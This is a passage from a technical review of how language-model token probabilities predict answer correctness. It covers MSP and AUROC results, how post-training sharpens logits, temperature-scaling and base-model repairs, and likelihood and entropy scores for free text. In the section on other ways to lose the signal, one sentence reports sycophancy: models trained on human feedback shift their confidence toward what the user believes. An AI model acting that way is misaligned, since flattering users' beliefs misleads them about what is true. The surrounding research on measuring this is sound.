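The MSP predicted correctness worst on WinoGrande, where its average AUROC was 57.9%, compared with 67% to 72% on the other four datasets. Plaut and colleagues suggest that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick the model. In one example, Neil tells Craig that "he" has to look after a child because one of them did it last time, and readers could disagree about who is meant. They also note that accuracy on WinoGrande (59.3%) was similar to accuracy on the other datasets, so its questions did not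 seem harder to answer.

But WinoGrande has only two options per question, so guessing gets 50%, compared with 25% on a question with four options. Five of the 14 models had an accuracy between 49.8% and 52.2%, hardly better than guessing. No confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, and the AUROC for these five was between 49.8% and 55.9%. The two most accurate models on WinoGrande, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, had AUROCs of 77.7% and 74.0%. Low ability therefore probably explains much of the poor result.

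The correlations rest on 14 models from seven families. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy and AUROC runs from about 0.53 to 0.94, so a positive relationship is fairly secure. For accuracy and calibration error, it runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve substantially as models get better. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because models from the same family resemble each other. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) found that calibration error rose with accuracy in another set of models, with an average correlation of 0.76. It also found almost no correlation between calibration error and AUROC across models, which supports treating calibration and ranking as separate matters.

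A single model's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to its AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 59.9% and 75.7%. Developers therefore have to measure AUROC for the model they are using.

The experiment also covers only answers that a single token can express, and the researchers left longer answers to future work.

### Newer chat models

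All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. Few researchers have repeated the test on models from 2025 and 2026, and fewer still on reasoning models. The 80-model study by Tao and colleagues is not a repeat of that test, because it averaged token probabilities over the whole reply.

The closest replications mostly reproduce the original result. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tested how well the MSP predicts correctness for four small post-trained models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. The AUROC was 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 79.1% for Ministral 8B and 74.3% for SmolLM3 3B, but only 65.0% for Qwen3 8B. A probe trained on Qwen's hidden states at the answer token reached 82.9%, so the network contained information about its errors that the MSP did not capture. For Llama and Ministral, the same kind of probe added less than half a point.

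How much information about correctness the MSP misses also depends on the task. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) compared the MSP with a trained probe on nine Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It ranked each model's answers by confidence under each method, then averaged the error rate as less confident answers were added. On MMLU, the probe lowered this average by less than 4 percentage points for six of the nine models and by 21.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but raised it slightly for DeepSeek 67B. On a summarization task, the probe lowered the average by between 9.7 and 21.1 points for every model. Unlike the MSP, which needs no labels, the probe needed thousands of labelled answers for each dataset.

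Results on medical questions are weaker. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports AUROCs of 73.6% in English and 64.8% in Arabic for a Qwen model, and 61.5% and 59.5% for Jais, a model built for Arabic. All four are better than guessing. The English and Arabic questions came from different benchmarks, so the gap between languages may be due to differences in the questions.

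*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the probabilities that base, chat and reasoning models from several developers assign to answer letters. Many chat models, though not the Mistral models, put nearly all of their probability on one letter for almost every question. The paper calls this polarization and argues that a polarized model's probabilities can no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and that rescaling cannot restore this ability.

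Their evidence does not fully support that argument. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.999 look the same on a reliability diagram, but they still rank one answer above the other. Müller and colleagues chose not to use AUROC as a criterion because they were studying calibration. Polarization does cause problems if scores get so close to 1 that rounding makes them tie, or if a user applies a fixed threshold such as 0.9.

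The most recent model with a published test is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and its token probabilities predicted correctness poorly. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) ran the model with reasoning switched off and recorded the probability of the token that carried the answer. That probability had an AUROC of 67.0% on 915 difficult diagnostic cases and 56.0% on 500 questions about research abstracts. It averaged 96% on the diagnostic cases, where accuracy was 79%, and 98% on the abstract questions, where accuracy was 77%. The probabilities that the model stated in the same replies were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 72.8% and 78.6%.

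Llama 3 70B had about the same accuracy in the study by Plaut and colleagues, and its AUROC was 81.7%. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, and the developers of the diagnostic set had removed cases that language models solved easily. One exploratory analysis of one model is too little evidence to reject the link between accuracy and AUROC, but it does not support the prediction that MSPs become more informative as models improve.

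### Reasoning models

A model that reasons before answering has usually written its conclusion by the time it gives the answer letter. The letter's probability may then mostly reflect how likely the model is to repeat that conclusion.

Token probabilities can be almost useless for detecting errors when a model reasons in writing before it answers, even in ordinary chat models. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the maximum probability in the final output had an AUROC of 53.3% for Qwen and 49.4% for Llama. Llama 3 8B reached 76.2% on the same benchmark when Plaut and colleagues asked it for only the answer letter. The two studies may not have taken the probability from the same tokens, but the difference is large.

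Yu and colleagues recovered a useful signal by reading the probabilities earlier. They cut the reasoning off after each step, added a short request for the answer, and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually chose. Averaging these probabilities over the steps gave an AUROC of 75.2% for Qwen and 82.1% for Llama. The method needs one extra pass through the network per step, but no labelled answers or additional text from the model.

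Reasoning models differ by developer. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral concentrated their probability on one answer letter as much as ordinary chat models did. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability over several letters and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weigh several options while reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one early. The Magistral result is less certain because the model often failed to stop reasoning, so the researchers had to cut it off and insert a sentence asking for the letter.

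Averaging over the whole chain of reasoning avoids relying on one token, but it changes what the score measures. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares how well four such averages separate right from wrong answers to the same question with how well they rank different questions. The averages were better at ranking questions in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the difference was statistically clear in 34. A high average therefore often means that the question was easy, which helps little in choosing between two answers to it.

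## Why can token probabilities stay informative after they lose calibration?

Post-training makes most chat models overconfident, but their token probabilities still tend to be lower for wrong answers. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. This is likely because post-training exaggerates the base model's preferences while mostly preserving their order. The argument is supported partly by proofs and partly by experiments, but the link between rewards and the model's earlier beliefs is still a conjecture.

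### Log loss and the base model

Base models learn by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, or log loss, and correcting miscalibration reduces that loss. A model that is 70% confident on a group of two-option questions but gets only 60% of them right has an average loss of $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3$, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved a general version of this for any way of grouping a model's possible replies, such as by meaning. The model is perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no rule that adjusts the probability of its top group based on its confidence would reduce its loss.

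The theorem does not prove that real models reach this point, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They can prove only weaker versions of that claim. They also argue that the improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its replies will divide among the groups. This prediction is simple for lettered multiple-choice questions because the next token is the answer.

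Their experiments fit the theory. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned in writing first were underconfident on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its result before working it out. The researchers also trained a small adapter on Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the adapter predicted this distribution well.

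For multiple choice, the main evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that large base models were well calibrated. This held across the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on TruthfulQA and LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models. Accuracy and calibration error showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG-bench tasks, so good calibration did not depend on easy questions. When the researchers turned the same tasks into true-or-false questions, the largest model was overconfident only at probabilities near 0 or 1. It was also biased against choosing "none of the above", even with 20 worked examples in the prompt.

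### Rewards multiply the starting probabilities

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score, called the reward, for each answer it produces. The reward can come from a second network trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so that training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

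Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model is usually a base model that has been trained further, also with log loss, on example instructions.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

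$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and applies it to rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks.

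The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach, and it does not by itself imply overconfidence. That takes a further assumption, namely that answers the starting model thought likely tend to earn higher rewards. If the reward is $c \ln \pi_0(y)$ plus a constant, with $c$ positive, then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power and renormalizing them is the same as multiplying every logit by that power. Reinforcement learning would then sharpen the distribution as a lower temperature does.

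Calibration gives some reason to expect rewards of roughly this kind. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model knows nothing about a question beyond its own calibrated probabilities. The expected reward of each answer is then its starting probability. With two options and a probability of $p$ on the preferred one, the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by $(2p-1)/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69, which roughly doubles the log-odds, and 0.90 becomes 0.98, which multiplies them by about 1.7. The effect is therefore close to a single multiplier. It is uncertain whether actual post-training works like this, because rewards also depend on style and a model can learn new facts during training.

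### Two options: the order survives

Suppose a calibrated model answers two-option questions, giving its chosen option a probability of 0.60 on half of them and 0.90 on the other half. Post-training then multiplies its logits by 2.5. The log-odds for the first group rise from 0.41 to 1.01, so 0.60 becomes 0.73, and 0.90 becomes 0.996. The model picks the same options as before, so it is still right 60% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second.

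The expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from zero to about 0.11. The AUROC is still 0.70, because every answer in the second group still scores higher than every answer in the first. Dividing the logits by 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different sets of questions. We would expect this if training had mostly sharpened the distribution. But it was a quick experiment on one family of models, and they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature can fix.

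*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three training methods on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, which applies log loss to example answers; group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning; and direct preference optimization (DPO). The experiment gave Qwen3 4B, a chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning, 1,600 more training steps on seven tasks. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for free-text answers, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

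| Further training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 80.6 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 80.9 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 78.5 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 87.9 | 0.034 |

More reinforcement learning left the ranking almost unchanged, as expected from the sharpening argument. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both GRPO and DPO, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they "degraded confidence reliability". It fell partly because accuracy rose closer to the overconfident scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data improved the ranking by 7 points, so the choice of objective seems to affect discrimination as well as calibration.

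Sharpened scores are also hard to use with a threshold. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most of the model's scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

### Four options: the order can change

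With more than two options, sharpening can reorder questions even when it treats every logit alike. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and those of another question 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is higher for the first. Doubling the logits squares the probabilities before renormalizing them:

$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.50^2}{0.50^2 + 0.17^2 + 0.17^2 + 0.16^2} \approx 0.75$$

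The second question now has the higher MSP. Sharpening favors a top option that is much more likely than each of the others. In the second question, the top option is about three times as likely as the runner-up, while in the first it is 1.2 times as likely. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the new ranking is worse.

A temperature of 2 reverses the distortion if the user can see the probabilities of all four options. The MSP alone is not enough, because an MSP of 0.60 could have come from many different starting distributions. For the same reason, temperature scaling can change AUROC when there are three or more options. It never changes which option comes first within a question, but it can change how questions rank against one another.

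### Other ways to lose the signal

Rewards unrelated to correctness can also change how answers rank by probability. Suppose human raters like the style of one answer, which adds $2\beta$ to its reward relative to the only alternative. Its log-odds rise by 2, so a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.92. It now ranks above an answer to another question that has a probability of 0.90 and was unaffected by style. An equal bonus for every possible answer cancels out when the probabilities are renormalized, so only differences in reward between answers matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to sycophancy as a real case, in which models trained on human feedback shift their confidence toward what the user believes.

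The penalty for moving away from the starting model also matters. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective does not involve the base model when $\beta = 0$. If only one answer to each question earned the top reward, every MSP would be 1, and MSP could no longer rank the answers. Training normally stops well before reaching this optimum, so what remains of the signal depends on the starting model and the length of training, which the formula for the optimum does not cover.

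Calibration can also depend on the details of the training algorithm. Xie, Liu and Yao argue that reinforcement learning inherently produces overconfidence, because it keeps adding probability to any output with even a slight advantage. But when Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including results of biological experiments, only GRPO made the predictions overconfident. Proximal policy optimization and REINFORCE leave-one-out gave well-calibrated predictions. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, and removing that step fixed the problem. Predicting a probability is a different task from choosing an answer letter, so the result may not carry over to the MSP, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always break calibration.

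*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proves that training on reward alone is not a consistent way to optimize what it calls calibration. To address this, it adds a training term that approximates the AUROC, a measure of ranking. With this term, training improved accuracy and confidence together on two small Qwen mathematics models.

Using the raw probability of the model's chosen label as the score can hide some of the signal, because a low value may only mean that the model spread its probability over tokens outside the list of options. Xie, Liu and Yao divided this probability by the total probability of all valid labels. This raised the average AUROC for Gemma 3 4B from 53.8% to 74.8%, but had almost no effect for GLM-4 9B.

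### Why unfamiliar questions get lower probabilities

Sharpening can preserve a signal only if the network was already less confident on difficult questions. Calibrated pretraining is one source of that signal. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found another in image classifiers, where softmax confidence distinguished familiar from unfamiliar kinds of image with AUROCs of 75% to 99%. Methods designed to make this distinction typically raised AUROC by only 1 to 5 points.

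Their explanation starts from the logit of class $i$, which is the product of a weight vector $w_i$ and the network's final activations $z$:

$$w_i^\top z = \|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. A classifier learns to keep the features that separate its training classes and filter out the rest. An unfamiliar image has few of those features, so its activations tend to be smaller and to point in unusual directions. The length $\|z\|$ multiplies every logit, so a short vector flattens the probabilities as a high temperature would.

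The layout of the weight vectors matters too. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits with these vectors frozen in various arrangements, then showed it pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every arrangement, but the network did well at detecting the clothing as unfamiliar only with evenly spread vectors or the arrangement it had learned for itself. Softmax confidence fails when unfamiliar images produce the same final activations as familiar ones, and pretraining reduced this overlap. The same account may not hold for language models, because a question can use familiar words and still ask for a fact the model lacks.

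Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied that situation in Llama 2 7B. They propose that fine-tuning on questions outside a model's knowledge teaches it a blind guess, which it then uses for similar questions later. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies on MMLU questions. The correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D for the first copy and split evenly between B and C for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

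A low MSP on unfamiliar questions is therefore partly a product of the fine-tuning data. If nearly all the unfamiliar examples had the answer B, the blind guess would presumably be a confident B. Reinforcement learning weakens the effect further. When the four letters are equally likely to be right, spreading probability evenly across them minimizes log loss, but always choosing the same letter earns the same average reward as choosing at random. In the researchers' reinforcement-learning experiments, models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and they increasingly abstained when abstaining carried no penalty. A model trained to abstain may give abstaining a very high probability, and its MSP then reflects something other than knowledge of the answer.

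### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format, which marks who wrote each part of the text, also affects a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates this effect from that of post-training, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, ECE was on average 13.1 percentage points higher in the post-trained models than in the base models. Adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7 points, so the format is a minor cause of miscalibration when confidence comes directly from the probabilities of the answer letters.

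Whose answer it is matters more when the model is asked to assess it. The researchers showed the models every option for each question, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 points for a stated percentage and 26.8 points for phrases such as "somewhat high". It varied widely between models. For phrases, it was 46 points in Qwen3 30B but 2.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

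Putting the answer in the user's message before asking for the model's confidence reduces the bias. This lowered ECE by an average of 9.8 points for P(True) and 26.1 for confidence expressed in phrases, without retraining or labelled answers. A bias that raised confidence equally for every answer would not change their ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration, Brier scores and average confidence, which do not show how much the bias changes the ranking.

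### Repairs that use a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The usual procedure is to choose the $T$ that minimizes log loss on labelled answers. If post-training multiplied all the logits by the same factor, a single value of $T$ is enough to correct them.

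*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a temperature that works for one dataset often fails on another. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found a single temperature that worked on three sets of questions. The difference suggests that post-training does not always sharpen probabilities evenly. Instead of scaling the temperature, Jin and colleagues fine-tune the model to spread its probabilities more widely, while a second objective keeps its answers accurate.

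Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, add a layer that predicts a temperature for each token from the hidden state. They train this layer on a general set of instructions and responses, with a loss that pushes the model toward certainty when its top token matches the response and toward spreading probability evenly across tokens when it does not. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, ECE was 0.298 without scaling, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with the adaptive version. The single temperature did poorly partly because the researchers fitted it to whole responses, in which few tokens contain the answer.

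Adaptive scaling gives each question its own temperature, so it can improve or worsen the ranking of questions. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, it reduced ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score at 0.200. Better calibration should have lowered the Brier score, so the method probably made the ranking worse. A single temperature achieved almost the same ECE with a Brier score of 0.185.

### Repairs that use the base model

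Labelled answers are often unavailable, but the base model's probabilities can be used instead. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. Doing this for all questions makes the chat model underconfident. Suppose the chat model gives A a probability above 0.5 on a two-option question and the base model gives it only 0.3. No temperature can bring the chat model's probability for A below 0.5, so the fit keeps raising $T$ to get as close as possible.

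Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same option. The two models are equally accurate on those questions, so if the base model's confidence is calibrated, it is calibrated for the other model too. DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% achieved by temperature scaling with labels. The base model can come from another developer. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, DACA reduced the ECE of GPT-4o on a set of medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

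Luo and colleagues tested DACA mainly on multiple-choice questions, though they say it extends to open-ended ones. BaseCal, the method by Tan and colleagues in which the base model scores the chat model's answer, handles free text directly but requires running a second model. To avoid running the base model on every answer, they also offer a version that learns a linear map from the chat model's final hidden states to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to the result. Training the map requires pairs of hidden states but no labels. Compared with the best other label-free methods, the full version reduced ECE by an average of 43% and the linear-map version by 35%.

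The results for Llama 3.1 8B also show whether the base model adds anything beyond a temperature. The dashes mark free-text questions, for which Tan and colleagues report no DACA result.

| Method | Labels | MMLU ECE | MMLU Brier | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's own probabilities | No | 0.107 | 0.215 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.031 | 0.202 | 0.023 | 0.170 |
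| DACA | No | 0.047 | 0.180 | – | – |
| BaseCal, linear map | No | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.185 |
| BaseCal, full base model | No | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.031 | 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, adjusting a single temperature gave as good an ECE and Brier score as using the full base model, as expected if post-training had only sharpened the scores. On MMLU, the two had similar ECEs, but the base model's Brier score was much lower, probably because its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. That would mean some of the ranking was lost in post-training there. But DACA also had a lower Brier score than ordinary temperature scaling, even though it too adjusts only a temperature, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the methods computed confidence on multiple-choice questions.

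## How is uncertainty measured when the answer is free text?

Free text has no single token whose probability can serve as the confidence score. A model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". The second reply starts with "It", and the probability of that token has little to do with whether the model will name the right city. The model also splits its probability among the three replies, although they mean the same thing.

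Some methods combine the token probabilities of one answer into a single score. Others sample several answers and measure how far their meanings differ, which takes more computation but can ignore differences in wording.

### Sequence likelihood and answer length

The simplest score for a whole answer is its sequence likelihood, the product of its token probabilities. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of hundreds of probabilities becomes too small to store accurately:

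$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s$ is an answer of $N$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer has a likelihood of 0.28. The longer answer looks much less certain, even though the model was equally sure of every token in both.

Length normalization divides the sum by the number of tokens:

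$$\bar{p}(s \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists perplexity as a separate score, but perplexity is one divided by this mean, so it ranks answers the same way.

Normalizing by length does not always help. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That can be wrong for trivia questions, where the reference answer is a word or two and a long reply may be a sign that the model is unsure. In their experiments, normalization had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage with both short and longer answers, and no effect on TriviaQA.

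An average can also hide a single low-probability token. *CoT-UQ* (2025) includes the lowest token probability among its baselines for this kind of score. The table compares three invented answers.

| Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twelve at 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eleven at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

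The second and third answers have almost the same likelihood and the same mean, but in the third, all the uncertainty comes from one token. The answer is worth checking if that token is a name or a date, but the low probability probably doesn't matter if the token is "the".

### Token entropy and relevance

Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the chosen token:

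$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid s_{<i}, x)\,\log p(v \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The score for an answer is usually the average of $H_i$ over its tokens. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one alternative token has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 nats. Sequence likelihood is the same in both cases. Token entropy also requires the alternatives' probabilities, which a provider may not return in full, and it still increases with uncertainty about phrasing.

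Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, try to remove the doubt about phrasing by giving more weight to tokens that carry meaning. They delete each token in turn and use a small language model to measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. The size of the change, rescaled so that the weights add up to one, becomes the token's weight $\tilde{R}_i$, and the score is

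$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{R}_i \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

One of their examples is the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. If "of" has a probability of 0.2 and the other three tokens have 0.9 each, "of" accounts for 84% of the negative log-likelihood, although "density" alone would answer the question. Weighting the four tokens 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, in order, gives a score of 0.18, compared with 0.48 when they count equally.

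In CoQA answers from the base model OPT 13B, Duan and colleagues found that most tokens added little to the meaning, yet together accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. Weighting tokens to correct for this raised the average AUROC only from 67.5% to 67.8% over four chat models and two sets of questions. Most of the improvement came from a second correction, which reached 72.7% by raising an answer's probability when other sampled answers resemble it.

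### The case for a single greedy answer

A single answer may still be enough to measure uncertainty. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) give a theoretical argument for using the likelihood of the most likely answer, without normalization. Their argument starts from proper scoring rules, which grade probabilistic forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting the true probabilities. Each proper scoring rule leads to its own measure of uncertainty.

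The usual choice is the logarithmic score, which leads to entropy. Entropy is a sum over every possible answer. Since a vocabulary can contain more than a hundred thousand tokens, nobody can list all the possible answers, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. The zero-one score considers only whether an answer is the most likely one. It leads to a much simpler measure:

$$U(x) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x), \qquad y^* = \arg\max_{y} p(y \mid x)$$

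Finding the most likely answer $y^*$ exactly is also infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. They call the resulting score G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each maximum in the sum is a maximum softmax probability (MSP), so G-NLL extends the multiple-choice score to a whole answer. Aichberger and colleagues report that, across different models, sizes, training stages and tasks, G-NLL matches or beats methods that need several samples.

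Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding returns the answer that starts with A, which has probability 0.30, even though the one that starts with B has probability 0.36. The theory also concerns strings rather than meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" still split the probability between them.

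Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, object that one answer can give a poor picture of the other plausible ones. Their score uses the $K$ most likely answers in a sample, with probabilities $p_1 \geq \dots \geq p_K$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i} + \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Big) \log \frac{1}{p_K}$$

They prove that this is never larger than the entropy over all answers. For three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.69 with $K = 1$, 0.80 with $K = 2$ and 0.94 with $K = 3$, which is the full entropy. With $K = 1$ it equals the negative log-likelihood of the top answer.

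The extra answers helped some models much more than others. Nguyen and colleagues used about 100 validation questions to choose a probability cutoff for each model and dataset. They tested five models on TriviaQA and SciQ's science questions. Their score had the same AUROC as the top answer's likelihood in three of the ten model-dataset pairs, and was 0.2 to 11.8 points higher in the other seven. The two large gains were both for Llama 2 13B.

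### Likely answers are not always right

All these scores rely on the assumption that right answers tend to be more likely than wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping tested this assumption in *When are likely answers right?* (2026), using base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Most prompts asked the model to reason step by step, so the likelihood included the reasoning as well as the final answer.

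Across questions in the same benchmark, more likely responses were often more accurate. This relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. It was mostly positive for post-trained models, but often negative for base models on the instruction-following benchmark. It also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate, and the correlation between its strength and model accuracy was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Dividing by response length barely changed how well likelihood ranked the responses.

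Likelihood was much less useful for comparing answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses to each prompt and calculated the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness. The correlations were as often negative as positive and averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. Weighting responses by probability in a vote on the final answer often gave lower accuracy than counting them equally.

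One likely explanation is that a hard question lowers the probability of every answer to it, so likelihood partly measures difficulty. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so differences in their likelihood may come mostly from wording and length. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found a similar pattern for averages over chains of reasoning. A likelihood score can therefore help decide which questions to pass to a person, but it is a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question.

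These results come from small models, and Zenn and Geiping limited each response to 3,072 tokens. They switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode for the main experiments because, with it on, the models often reached the limit before answering. Larger reasoning models may behave differently.

### Different wordings share probability

Kuhn and colleagues use the capital of France to show the problem with counting every wording as a separate answer. In their first scenario, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and in the second it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The likelihood of "Paris" (0.5) and the entropy over the three strings (0.94 nats) are the same in both, although in the second scenario the model puts 0.9 of its probability on the right city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers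 it to 0.33 nats.

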